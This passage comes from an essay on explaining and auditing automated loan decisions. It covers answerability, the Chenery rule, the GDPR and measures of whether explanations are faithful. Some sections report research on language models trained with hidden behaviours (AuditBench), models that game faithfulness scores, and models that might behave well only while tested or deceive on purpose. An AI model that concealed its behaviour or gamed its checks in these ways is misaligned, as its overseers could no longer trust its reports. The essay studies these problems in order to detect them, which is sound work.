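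An overseer can also be wrong or biased, so it seems to need an overseer of its own, and so on without end. The Etzionis quote the Roman poet Juvenal on this problem and admit that they have "no new answer". They hope, at best, for an off-switch within easy reach on every smart machine, including the overseers. They would give final authority to the people who build and use these machines, since those people are responsible for them.

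This doesn't fit well with their reason for wanting guardians, which is that people cannot follow what operational programs do. Someone who cannot follow a program will often not know when to switch it off. At the lender, final authority would also go to the party the audit was supposed to check. R Street Institute's *Experts* reports an alternative from Caleb Watney, a technology policy analyst, who would make the guardians' inputs and functions public so that "everyone watches the watcher", but this would help only if someone competent examined them.

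The regress is less serious for simple audits. The Etzionis point out that a circuit breaker is quite reliable even though it is far cruder than the electrical system it protects. An auditor that changes the postcodes on applications and counts refusals can be crude too. Anyone who doubts its report can submit the same pairs of applications and count again, without having to trust a cleverer auditor.

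But someone has to choose which features to change. If the lender used a language model to make its decisions and a copy of it to design the audit, the copy might never propose testing postcodes. Similarly, none of the tests that language models devised for AXIS involved a driver breaking the rules.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports this worry. It measured how often language models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for chance agreement, and found that a model acting as judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself. It also found that when strong models learned from a weaker model's answers, much of their improvement depended on the two models knowing different things. These results are a good reason not to let a model check its own copy, although the experiments did not involve audits of loan decisions.

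*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested AI auditors more directly, on 102 scientific tasks from a benchmark, which is a set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 defects, including instructions that made a task impossible and scoring that rejected correct answers. Different models were good at catching different kinds of error, which suggests that a lender should use more than one. However, all 12 defects were found through auditing, so the count would not include any defect that every auditor missed.

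*AuditBench* (2026) avoided this problem by planting the faults. It trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then set AI agents to find the behaviours. The agents succeeded most often with tools that helped them question a model from outside, which is encouraging for Etzioni and Li's approach. Models that learned their behaviour from artificial documents were the easiest to audit, and tools for reading a model's internal states also helped with those. On some models trained in other ways, tools that worked on the easier models often made the agents do worse. An auditor that finds every postcode rule planted in practice models could therefore still miss one in the lender's model.

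## The case that decision-makers must give their own reasons

An audit or a well-tested explainer could show the woman that she would have got the loan at an address across the river. She might believe it and still want the officer to tell her why he turned her down. Some philosophers hold that no separate explainer can do this for him, because being responsible for a decision includes giving one's own reasons for it. American courts make a related demand of government agencies, and European law requires companies to explain some automated decisions. These demands differ, and a separate explainer can meet some of them.

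### Answering for a decision

Philosophers call the first idea answerability. Kiener (2023) describes it as concerning when it is fitting, or even obligatory, for people to explain, justify or excuse their conduct to others. On this description, the duty comes from the connection between the conduct and the person's moral agency, not from any good the answer might do.

Much of the recent discussion draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) defended a view inspired by the book, though she thought Scanlon had since abandoned parts of that view. She holds that people are morally responsible for something if it would make sense, in principle, to demand that they justify it. The demand makes sense only for things that reflect their own judgements about what counts as a reason for what. Nobody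 can justify their height, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a causal explanation.

Suppose the officer's Companion correctly traces his refusal to the woman's postcode and an old default nearby. This explains the refusal as an effect with a cause, much as one might explain his height. She may also want to know why he thought a stranger's default justified refusing her. If she objects that the default has no bearing on whether she would repay, he can defend the inference, give it up or apologize. The Companion might predict which he would do, but it can't respond on his behalf.

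An answer therefore has to give the decision-maker's actual reason and offer it as a justification. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) defines answering for an action as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. Citing a rule from the lending handbook would offer a justification for the refusal, but the rule wouldn't be the officer's reason. The Companion's report would identify his reason, but nobody would be offering that reason as a justification.

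Such exchanges may not achieve much. Tierney, in *How Can We Answer for Answerability?*, cites research in which asking people for their reasons did not change their beliefs, and wonders how anyone can successfully hold others answerable. That would be a serious problem if the point of asking were to improve the officer. It matters less on Kiener's account, which doesn't base the duty on its benefits, but the woman could reasonably want the exchange to be more than a formality.

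### How much calls for an answer

Smith was replying to David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), whose main title she reused. Shoemaker argued for three distinct kinds of responsibility. An attitude is attributable to someone if it reflects on their character. They are answerable for it if others can assess the reasons they take to justify it, and accountable if others may sanction them for it. He objected that theories like Scanlon's confuse attributability with answerability and overlook the importance of accountability.

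Smith recounted two of Shoemaker's examples. In one, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted for years that she wants something else, and she quietly gives up hope. In the other, Martha discovers that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought Martha was holding George merely answerable in the first case and accountable in the second. Smith saw only a difference in how badly George had behaved. She pointed out that if Martha finally shouted at George about the carnations, nothing about him would have changed, so he couldn't have acquired a new kind of responsibility.

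The dispute over attributability matters more for an explainer. Shoemaker imagined the mother of a serial killer who can't stop caring about her son, even though she judges him worthless. Her love reveals something about her, but he thought it would be pointless to demand that she justify it, because it doesn't rest on reasons. Smith suspected that it does rest on reasons, since a mother who had given her son up at birth and never seen him again presumably wouldn't feel such love. She admitted that neither of them could prove their view with examples.

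The officer's fear of lending in one district could be like the mother's love. If Shoemaker is right about such feelings, the officer may have no justification to give, and the Companion's causal account would be the most anyone could offer. If Smith is right, the fear probably contains a judgement that people from that district are bad risks, and he has to defend that judgement or drop it. Smith makes an exception for genuine phobias, but the officer's fear of lending in one district is unlikely to be one.

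Smith's view leaves room for an outside explainer. She says that people can be answerable for reasons they never consciously considered or no longer remember, as long as they had those reasons and can fairly be expected to defend them. Someone who sincerely believes in equality may still treat a person's race as a reason not to hire her, and Smith thinks others can demand a justification for that. So the officer can owe the woman an answer about her postcode even if he does not know that it influenced him, and someone else may have to find that reason before he can answer for it.

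### Whether a machine can answer

The toy scoring model makes no judgements about reasons, so on Smith's view asking it for a justification makes no more sense than asking the officer to justify his height. The people who can answer are those at the lender who put her district on the list and set the deduction at 15 points.

More capable machines are harder to classify. Kropf, in *Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026), divides answerability into a subjective dimension (the actor's reasons and justifications) and an objective one (how comprehensible and morally good the explanation is). He argues that people can meaningfully treat care robots as answerable even though the robots are not accountable as humans are. The people affected may be entitled to demand an explanation from the robot itself. He accepts that current robots can meet the sincerity requirement only in a minimal sense.

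Suppose a robot refuses to help an old man out of bed, and he asks why. A separate explainer with access to the robot's records might tell him, more clearly than the robot could, that the robot's sensors had detected a wet floor. The explanation would then be comprehensible, which is part of Kropf's objective dimension. The explainer could only report the subjective part, but if the robot's sincerity is minimal, the man loses little by hearing the reason from another program. He would lose much more if a nurse refused to help him and sent a program to explain.

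So the case for requiring decision-makers to give their own reasons is stronger for people than for machines. This is awkward for Wilks, because an outside explainer would otherwise seem most useful for people, whom engineers can't redesign.

### The Chenery rule

American law has a more definite version of this demand. The US Supreme Court case *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943) concerned a company that owned water, gas and electricity businesses. Its managers needed approval to reorganize it from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. While the Commission was considering a series of plans, the managers bought about 8% of the company's preferred shares. They paid about $328,000 for shares that, under the latest plan, would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million.

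The Commission would not let the managers convert those shares, and approved a plan under which they could only surrender them for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It accepted that they had bought honestly, openly and at a fair price, but said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust. In the Supreme Court, its lawyers made another argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that the Commission's long experience of reorganizations justified a strict rule.

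The Court ruled against the Commission. Earlier cases did not contain the principle the Commission claimed to find in them. The Court also could not uphold the order on the lawyers' argument, because the Commission had not relied on that argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the order had to be measured by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". The Court sent the case back to the Commission.

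Courts do not treat every decision-maker this way. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court upholds it, since sending the case back to get the same result would be a waste. Stack (2007) adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Frankfurter justified the difference by saying that an appeal court can supply a point of law itself but can't make a policy judgement that Congress has entrusted to an agency. The rule therefore both protects and limits the agency's authority. Stack argues that it is based on more than distrust of agency lawyers.

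Private lenders could adopt the Chenery rule too, although they are not agencies. Suppose the refusal letter cited the woman's postcode, and she complained to an ombudsman that the lender's policy forbids using it. The lender's lawyer might reply that £12,000 of debt on an income of £30,000 a year would have justified the refusal anyway. Under the rule, the ombudsman would disregard the lawyer's argument and send the application back for a new decision.

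An explainer would be in the lawyer's position if it searched for a respectable reason after the refusal, as the lathe program did for its plans. But if it reran the model and found that the postcode had determined the outcome, it would be giving evidence about the original decision, which the rule against new justifications doesn't obviously exclude.

The Chenery rule stops a decision-maker from changing its reasons later, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons it first gave were the real ones. A court applying the rule considers the grounds "upon which the record discloses" that the agency acted, which may differ from what motivated the people inside it. If the officer had written "debts too high" in the file, an ombudsman who looked only at the file would consider the debts and might never learn about the postcode.

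Three justices dissented. Hugo Black wrote for them that the Commission's reasons were already clear and that the Court was only making it use more words. Later events partly support him. The Commission ruled against the managers again, and the US Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, four years after its first ruling. According to Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation*, the majority thought the new order avoided the main error of the first. The managers still lost, but they got a better explanation, and the Commission had to give as its own a reason that it had previously left to its lawyers or said it had taken from the courts.

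### What a stated reason commits its giver to

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that people who state a reason commit themselves to it in future cases. Suppose a loan officer refuses a woman who owes 40% of what she earns and tells her, "Your debts are too high for your income." That reason applies to anyone in her position, even though he was deciding only her case. If the officer meant it, he should be just as reluctant to lend to another applicant who owes 40% of her income, and if he approves that application, he should explain why.

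Black made a similar point in his dissent, writing that a rule announced in a single case is "a general advertisement to the trade". Other managers would read the Commission's decision and know not to buy shares during a reorganization. They could not rely on the decision as guidance if the Commission could abandon its reason the following week without saying why.

The Companion's report creates no such commitment. If the Companion reports that the officer refuses people from a certain postcode, and the next day he approves someone from there, the report may have been wrong or he may have changed, but no one has broken a commitment. If he had given the postcode as his reason for refusing an earlier applicant and defended it, the later applicant could have expected a refusal, and the earlier one could have asked why he treated them differently.

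Commitment can also make people less forthcoming. An officer who knows that applicants will quote his reasons back at him may say only "We considered all the circumstances", which commits him to nothing. The Companion won't decide future loans, so it can be specific without committing itself. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes an explainer more honest in practice.

The scoring model already treats like cases alike, as long as nobody edits it. But the lender can change the list of districts overnight, so only the lender can give an applicant a reliable commitment that the model will stay the same.

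### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered a case similar to that of the woman and the scoring model. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet pointed to the data it held on her, which it had already disclosed. According to heise online's *ECJ*, those data showed very good credit, so the refusal remained unexplained.

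The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), summarizes the court's judgment on what this means. The controller, the organization responsible for using the data, must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

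The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy to withhold explanations. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A lender, for example, could not decide on its own to keep its points system from applicants.

A separate explainer could probably produce what the Court described. For the woman, it might write that the lender had used her income, debts and postcode, that her postcode had lowered her score by 15 points, and that she would have passed with 48 points if she had lived across the river. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so a program trained only to imitate plausible reasons would not be enough. A letter that truthfully named the salary she needed but left out her postcode would also be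 inadequate.

The duty to provide the explanation would still rest with the controller, whichever program had drafted it. But the controller is not always the party that refused the application. In a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023) held that producing a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* notes that the applicant might otherwise get no explanation, because the lender would probably not have the information and the agency would have no duty to give it.

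In that case the Court put the duty on the party that knew how the score was produced. This concern is more practical than Smith's and leaves more room for outside explainers. However, the GDPR recital quoted in the SCHUFA judgment lists an explanation alongside a person's rights to human intervention, to express her point of view and to challenge the decision. An explainer can help her use those rights, but somebody at the lender has to listen to her and be able to change the result. Because these rights concern automated decisions, they would apply to the scoring model's decision but not to one an officer made by himself.

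### Adopting someone else's account

A defender of separate explainers can reply that an institution may adopt an account it didn't write. The lender could read the explainer's report, send it to the woman under its own name and accept that future applicants will hold it to that account. The Chenery litigation gives this some support. The Court objected to the lawyers' argument because the Commission hadn't made it, and Frankfurter wrote that the problem would have been "very different" if the Commission had used its experience to issue a general rule.

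Adoption works if the lender decides again, as the Commission did, but it can't change the basis of the earlier decision. If the explainer reports that the postcode caused the refusal, and the lender's policy forbids using postcodes, the lender can hardly justify the refusal by adopting the report. It can admit that it used the postcode and reconsider the application without it, which in the toy model would mean approving the application. If the lender instead announced that it was refusing her for her debts, it would have to refuse everyone across the river who owed as much on the same income.

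Once the lender adopts the explainer's sentence as a rule for later applicants, whoever wrote the sentence has helped to decide those applications. To keep the explainer separate, the lender would have to write its own rules and use the explainer's reports only as evidence of its past practice.

Another reply is that people already give reasons on one another's behalf. Spokespersons explain ministers' decisions, and law clerks draft opinions for judges. A judge who reads a clerk's draft, corrects it and signs it has given her own reasons, even if she didn't choose the words. Decision-makers therefore don't have to compose an explanation themselves for the reasons in it to be their own.

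The comparison is limited, though. A clerk can ask the judge what she thinks before she issues the ruling, and the judge can change her mind if the draft is unconvincing. The Companion has to infer the officer's reasons after he has sent the refusal. If he signed two hundred of its reports a week without reading them, his signature would commit him to them as much as the judge is committed to her opinion, but he wouldn't have answered anyone, because an answer in Smith's sense also requires him to respond when the woman objects.

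### Answering for the right thing

The strongest reply to the objection is that a decision-maker may sincerely defend a reason that played no part in the decision. The officer tells the woman that her debts are too high, but he refused her because of her postcode, without realising it. Even if she persuaded him that £12,000 is not a lot to owe, he would still refuse the next person from her postcode. How often people mistake their own reasons is an empirical question, but if they often do, a right to the decision-maker's own reasons could mostly be a right to hear confabulations.

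An explainer could help the applicant ask a better question. If she knew the decision-maker would have approved the same application from across the river, she could ask him why her side of the river counts against her. He would then have to answer for what he did. This fits Smith's view well, because Smith doesn't think a person's avowed beliefs settle what he treats as a reason.

The officer might look for such a reason and not find one. He could then honestly say that he doesn't believe people from the district are bad risks, but that his decisions look as if he does, and offer to send her application to a colleague. This answer is odd, because he would be taking another party's word for his own motive. But only he can give it, and it is better than a sincere defence of the wrong motive.

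The lender can meet the demand for commitment by adopting the reasons, and it can satisfy the Chenery rule if it makes a fresh decision. The clerk example shows that someone else may draft the reasons, and the possibility of confabulation shows why a decision-maker's own account shouldn't be the only one. But none of these replies shows that the Companion could take the officer's place when the woman asks him to defend what he did. That part of the objection doesn't apply to an explainer for the scoring model, because the program was never going to defend itself and the woman's dispute is with the people who chose the 15 points.

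## How to check an explanation against the decision

Somebody has to check the reason the woman is given, whether it comes from the officer, the lender or a separate explainer, because a convincing reason can be false. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, notes that nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Researchers estimate it by comparing the explanation with what the decision-maker does. They test whether the explanation helps an observer predict other decisions, whether it names the factors that change a decision, whether it reveals a cause the researchers planted, and whether changing the internal state it names changes the decision.

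### Predicting other decisions

Somebody who reads a faithful explanation of the woman's refusal should get better at predicting what the lender would do with similar applications. Suppose one observer hears "Your debts are too high", and another hears "The lender refused you because of your postcode, and would have approved the same income and debts across the river". Both know the original application and the refusal, and both predict the toy scoring model's decisions on four altered versions. These are the predictions they would probably make:

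| Altered application | Score | Decision | Prediction from "debts" | Prediction from "postcode" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debts | 45 | refusal | approval | refusal |
| Across the river | 48 | approval | refusal | approval |
| Income of £40,000 | 53 | approval | refusal | refusal |
| Income of £32,000 and no debts | 49 | approval | approval | refusal |

The false explanation leads to one correct prediction and the true one leads to two. If the second observer also learned that an income of £36,500 would have been enough, she would get the third case right, but she would need to know the points system to get the last one right. The score therefore depends on completeness as well as truth, so a short, faithful explanation can score badly.

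Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a number. An observer, in their case another language model, sees the original case, the decision and an altered case, and predicts the new decision twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the decision-maker to see which predictions were right, and calculate the normalised simulatability gain:

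gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer gets 70 of 100 cases right without the explanation and 82 with it, the gain is 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.4, or 40% of the possible improvement. A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer. When Mayne and colleagues had 18 language models explain their own answers, the gains ranged from 0.11 to about 0.37.

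The average can hide harmful explanations. A net gain of 12 might mean that the explanations corrected 20 predictions and spoiled 8. Mayne and colleagues used five observers and separately counted the explanations that led all five to the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car go on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

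The result also depends on which altered cases the tester picks. Changing one feature at a time misses combinations. For example, the woman would get the loan if her debts were cleared and her income rose to £32,000, but not if only one of these changed. Random changes can produce applicants who could not exist. If a case is too different from the original, the observer needs knowledge that no explanation of the original decision would contain. An application from another town mostly tests whether the observer knows which of that town's districts are on the lender's list. Mayne and colleagues dealt with these problems by taking their altered cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

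No observer can perfectly predict a decision-maker that answers inconsistently. To find out how much this mattered, Mayne and colleagues ran two of their models repeatedly and calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. This observer would score 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other. The actual scores were about 0.35 for both, so inconsistency accounted for only part of the shortfall.

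An unfaithful explainer can pass some versions of this test by giving away the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had observers predict the same decision that the explanation was about. An explanation such as "We refused you because you did not qualify" makes that prediction easy without giving a reason for the decision. To correct for this, they separated explanations that revealed the decision to an observer who had not seen the case from those that did not, calculated the average gain in accuracy for each group, and took the mean of the two averages.

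Suppose an observer predicts 100 of the lender's decisions. She gets 70 right without explanations and 92 with them, so her accuracy rises by 0.22. In the 80 cases where the explanation reveals the decision, she goes from 56 right to 80, a gain of 0.30. In the other 20, she goes from 14 right to 12, a loss of 0.10. The adjusted score is the average of these two changes, (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10, which is less than half the unadjusted gain.

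Leaking isn't a sign of a bad explanation. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another. But when they paid people to rate explanations, leakage predicted the ratings better than anything else they measured, which is another reason not to choose explanations by how much people like them.

Telling the observer the original decision, as Mayne and colleagues did, makes this trick useless. The tester should also keep the altered cases secret, because an explainer that knew them in advance could slip their outcomes into its text. An explainer could also offer general truths, such as that lenders prefer high incomes, which would help an observer who knew nothing about lending but would be equally true of other lenders. A tester can catch this by giving the observer an explanation written for another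 lender and seeing whether it helps just as much.

Some tests derive the predictions from the explanation itself. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads the explanation and uses it to predict what the decision-maker will do in new situations, and the researchers run the decision-maker to check. An explainer can pass such a test by claiming very little, as in "The lender refuses people with no income and large debts", which will never be wrong. The paper therefore measures separately how often the predictions come true and how much of the decision-maker's behaviour they cover.

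An explainer can also name a change that would reverse the decision, and the tester can try it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this with language models. If the explainer tells the woman she needed £36,500, the tester submits that income and gets a score of exactly 46. Telling her to earn £200,000, clear her debts and move to another area would pass the test too, so the paper also measures how close the altered case stays to the original.

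### Whether it names what mattered

Prediction tests assess an explanation as a whole. To check whether the explanation names the right factors, a tester can add a factor to an application and see whether the decision and the explanation both change.

The toy model accepts only three entries, so this example uses a lender whose language model reads covering letters. The tester inserts a phrase such as "I work nights" into a letter, runs the model again and records whether the decision changes. She then asks for an explanation of the new decision and records whether it mentions night work. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that fails this test. A language model had to judge from a short description whether an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability that the description didn't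 settle the question. When the researchers described a nearby building as "greyish", it gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but not the building's colour.

Suppose the tester makes 100 insertions and gets these results:

| | Explanation mentions it | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the decision | 15 | 5 | 20 |
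| Insertion didn't change the decision | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

An earlier test, by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues, used only the top row. On that test the explainer mentions 15 of the 20 influential insertions, or 75%. But an explainer that repeated the whole letter every time would score 100% and tell the applicant nothing about which parts mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore correlate influence with mention over all four cells. They call the result the phi-CCT, after the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no quantities:

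phi = (15 × 70 − 5 × 10) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) = 1,000 ÷ 1,732 ≈ 0.58

The first term in the numerator is the product of the two cells in which influence and mention agree, and the second is the product of the two in which they disagree. Dividing by the square root of the product of the four totals keeps the result between −1 and 1. An explanation that repeats the whole letter no longer scores well, because what it mentions has no relation to what influenced the decision.

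Recording only whether the decision changed leaves out how much the probabilities changed. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out that an insertion that raises a probability from 49% to 51% can reverse a decision, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, despite its far larger effect. They measure the effect by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible outcomes. If the probability of refusal rises from 49% to 51%, the probability of approval falls by the same amount, and the distance is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. For the other insertion, it is 0.48. Correlating these distances with whether each explanation mentions the insertion shows whether explanations mention strong influences more often than weak ones.

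The finer measure needs the decision-maker's probabilities, which companies don't always disclose. In a 2025 comparison by Siegel and colleagues, the yes-or-no measure accounted for 92% of the variation in the finer one, so a tester without the probabilities loses little.

A more awkward problem is that phi depends on how many of the insertions change a decision. The explainer in the table mentions 75% of the influential insertions and 12.5% of the others. If it mentioned insertions at the same rates in a test of 1,000, of which only 40 changed a decision, it would mention 30 of those 40 and 120 of the other 960, and phi would fall to 0.34. Most random insertions don't change the decision. On one of the datasets that Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% changed a large model's answer. Phi therefore favours explainers that mention few insertions.

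Their remedy is to ask the explainer for accounts of several lengths. For each length, the tester plots the share of influential insertions the explainer mentions against the share of uninfluential ones, then joins the points and measures the area under the line. This area, which they call F-AUROC, is 0.5 for an explainer that mentions insertions at random and 1 for a perfect one. With a single length, the explainer above scores 0.81 in both experiments.

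A high score on any of these measures shows that the explanation tracks which insertions matter, but not that it makes sense. For example, "We refused you because people who work nights are such good borrowers" counts as a mention of night work. Siegel and colleagues add that if the insertions are always adjectives and adverbs, an explainer could learn to discuss only those. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) train models on a score of this kind. They watched for two other ways a model could raise its score: keeping explanations short to avoid wrong mentions, and copying long stretches of the letter when a mention seemed likely to raise the score.

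A separate explainer that saw both versions of the letter could score perfectly by naming the inserted phrase whenever the decision changed, without understanding anything else about the lender. The tester should therefore show it only the altered letter and the new decision.

### Planting a cause

Both tests can miss a cause that nobody thought to vary. If the tester plants the cause herself, she knows what the explainer should find.

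At the lender, someone testing the explainer might train a copy of the language model on invented applications in which every applicant who mentions night work is refused. She writes the rule down and seals it, gives the copy to the explainer, and then compares the explainer's account with the sealed rule. She should also include some copies with no planted rule, to catch an explainer that reports the same fault in every model.

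She must first check that the copy follows the rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in the inputs of five small decision models. The smallest followed them 33.7% of the time, and the others between 88% and 97%. The paper then scored explanation methods only on the cases where the model had followed the rule, since it would be unfair to penalize an explainer for missing a rule that had no effect. Some of these cases also contained a decoy that an explainer might wrongly pick out, such as an emotional sentence in a medical note.

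*AuditBench*, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, shows how much the scoring and the way the behaviours are planted matter. Each investigating agent questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if another language model judged any of them right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools. Agents that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the audited model to continue, agents succeeded 58% of the time.

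Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, since an explainer that knew the 14 possible behaviours in advance could list any ten and be right 71% of the time. The overall figure also combines very different results. With the best tool, agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from sample conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

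Finding a planted rule shows only that an explainer can find that sort of rule in a model trained in that way. The lender's real model may have learned its bias against certain districts gradually, from thousands of old defaults. An explainer could also pass the test by reporting the kinds of rules testers usually plant, without finding the rule in the model.

A failed check is easier to interpret than a passed one, and one check that can produce a failure is very easy to run. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on methods whose output stayed the same after researchers randomised the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which means those methods explain nothing about the model. A tester can do the same to the toy model by replacing its 2, 1 and 15 points with random numbers.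 If the explainer still gives debts as the reason, it is describing lenders in general.

### Changing the internal state

If a model infers each applicant's district from where they shop, an auditor who changes only postcodes will miss this. The auditor could detect it by changing the model's internal representation of the district.

This check is easy in the toy model. If the tester switches off the 15-point deduction for the woman's postcode and leaves her application unchanged, she gets the loan, but if the tester switches off the deduction for debts instead, she is still refused. An explanation based on her postcode therefore passes, and one based on her debts fails. In a neural network, the tester would alter activations, much as Roy and colleagues planted messages in their duck-collecting agent.

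*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes two tests for an explanation that claims a certain step determined the answer. Removing the step should reduce the model's confidence in proportion, and supplying that step alone should roughly restore the answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to models that make predictions from tables, the form in which lenders keep most of their data. To be accepted as an account of such a model, a simple rule must closely match the model's probabilities and decisions, with an accuracy within three percentage points of the model's. It must still match after an intervention that leaves intact only the parts of the model the rule names. A rule that merely agreed with the model on ordinary cases could fail this second test.

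Passing an intervention test is the best evidence that the named state helps to produce the decision, but it doesn't show that the explainer has described the state correctly. The state it calls "district" might be closer to "rents a flat". A large enough change can also make nearly any state look important, so the tester needs to make changes of the same size to states the explanation doesn't name, for comparison.

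A faithful explanation can also fail if the tester changes only one factor at a time. An applicant from the listed district who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000 scores 25. He would score 40 without the postcode deduction and 45 without the debt deduction, so he is still refused if either one is removed. If both are removed, he scores 60 and is approved. The right explanation is "your debts and your postcode together", but a tester who checked each factor separately would reject both.

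### When measures disagree

A tester who applies several measures may find that they favour different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common ones. Two of them start from the features that an explanation names and use s, a score for how strongly the model supports its decision:

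comprehensiveness = s(whole case) − s(case without the named features)

sufficiency = s(whole case) − s(named features alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing what mattered weakens the decision, and low sufficiency, because what mattered can support the decision by itself. The woman's postcode does well on comprehensiveness, because removing it turns the refusal into an approval. It does badly on sufficiency, because somebody with her postcode who earned £40,000 and owed nothing would score 65 and get the loan.

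The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a weight. A tester alters the features, and infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in s that the weights predict and the actual change. For any two of the three measures, Shanklin and colleagues found pairs of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite orders.

They don't think any single measure is the correct one. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a bare list of features could mean either that the lender would have approved the woman without them or that they were enough to get any applicant rejected. The tester has to choose a reading based on the explanation's purpose. The woman wants to know what would have got her the loan, so the first reading is the natural one.

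American law shows why such choices matter. A US lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Two acceptable ways to find them are to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or below the average of all applicants.

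These methods can give different answers about the same woman. Suppose people who just pass earn £32,000 and lose 3 points for their postcode on average, while applicants in general earn £40,000 and lose 6. She scores 4 points lower on income and 12 lower on postcode than the first group, but 20 lower on income and 9 lower on postcode than the second. If the notice gave only one reason, it would be her postcode under the first method and her income under the second, and the model did score both factors. A tester should therefore choose the comparison group before seeing which one suits the lender.

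### Whether these are tests of faithfulness at all

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the existing tests measure only self-consistency, which a faithful explainer must have but which isn't enough to make it faithful. A model could produce its answers and explanations in different ways and still have them agree on every tested case, and a model trained to deceive might do this deliberately. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests, which would be odd if the tests all measured the same thing.

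CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns, without anyone editing the input by hand. If "postcode" contributed a lot to the refusal but hardly at all to the letter explaining it, the score falls. The measure's developers regard this as a small step closer to the model's workings, but still call it a measure of consistency.

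Siegel and colleagues replied in their 2024 paper that if changing an input changes the output, the tester has learned that the decision-maker depends on that input in that context. An explanation can be right or wrong about that dependence. They also doubted that examining a model's internals is always safer, and cited a method for detecting from activations when a model gives an answer it "knows" to be false. Later researchers found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

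That reply seems right for the woman, who wants to know what the refusal depended on, because behaviour can show her that. It is less reassuring to somebody who worries that a model might behave well only while people are testing it. The objection also changes when the explainer is separate, because its account and the lender's decisions then come from two systems, and their agreement can't be explained by one system being consistent with itself. But the explainer might still agree with the lender on every tested case and be wrong about the next.

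Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise more practical objections to testing self-explanations by altering inputs. Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Removing a comma or asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so a tester may attribute a change to an inserted phrase when any edit would have caused it. Models sometimes ignore the input and rely on what they already know, and may still name a text's sentiment after the tester deletes every word that expressed it. Artificial inputs can also make a model refuse to answer, or contain patterns that it exploits.

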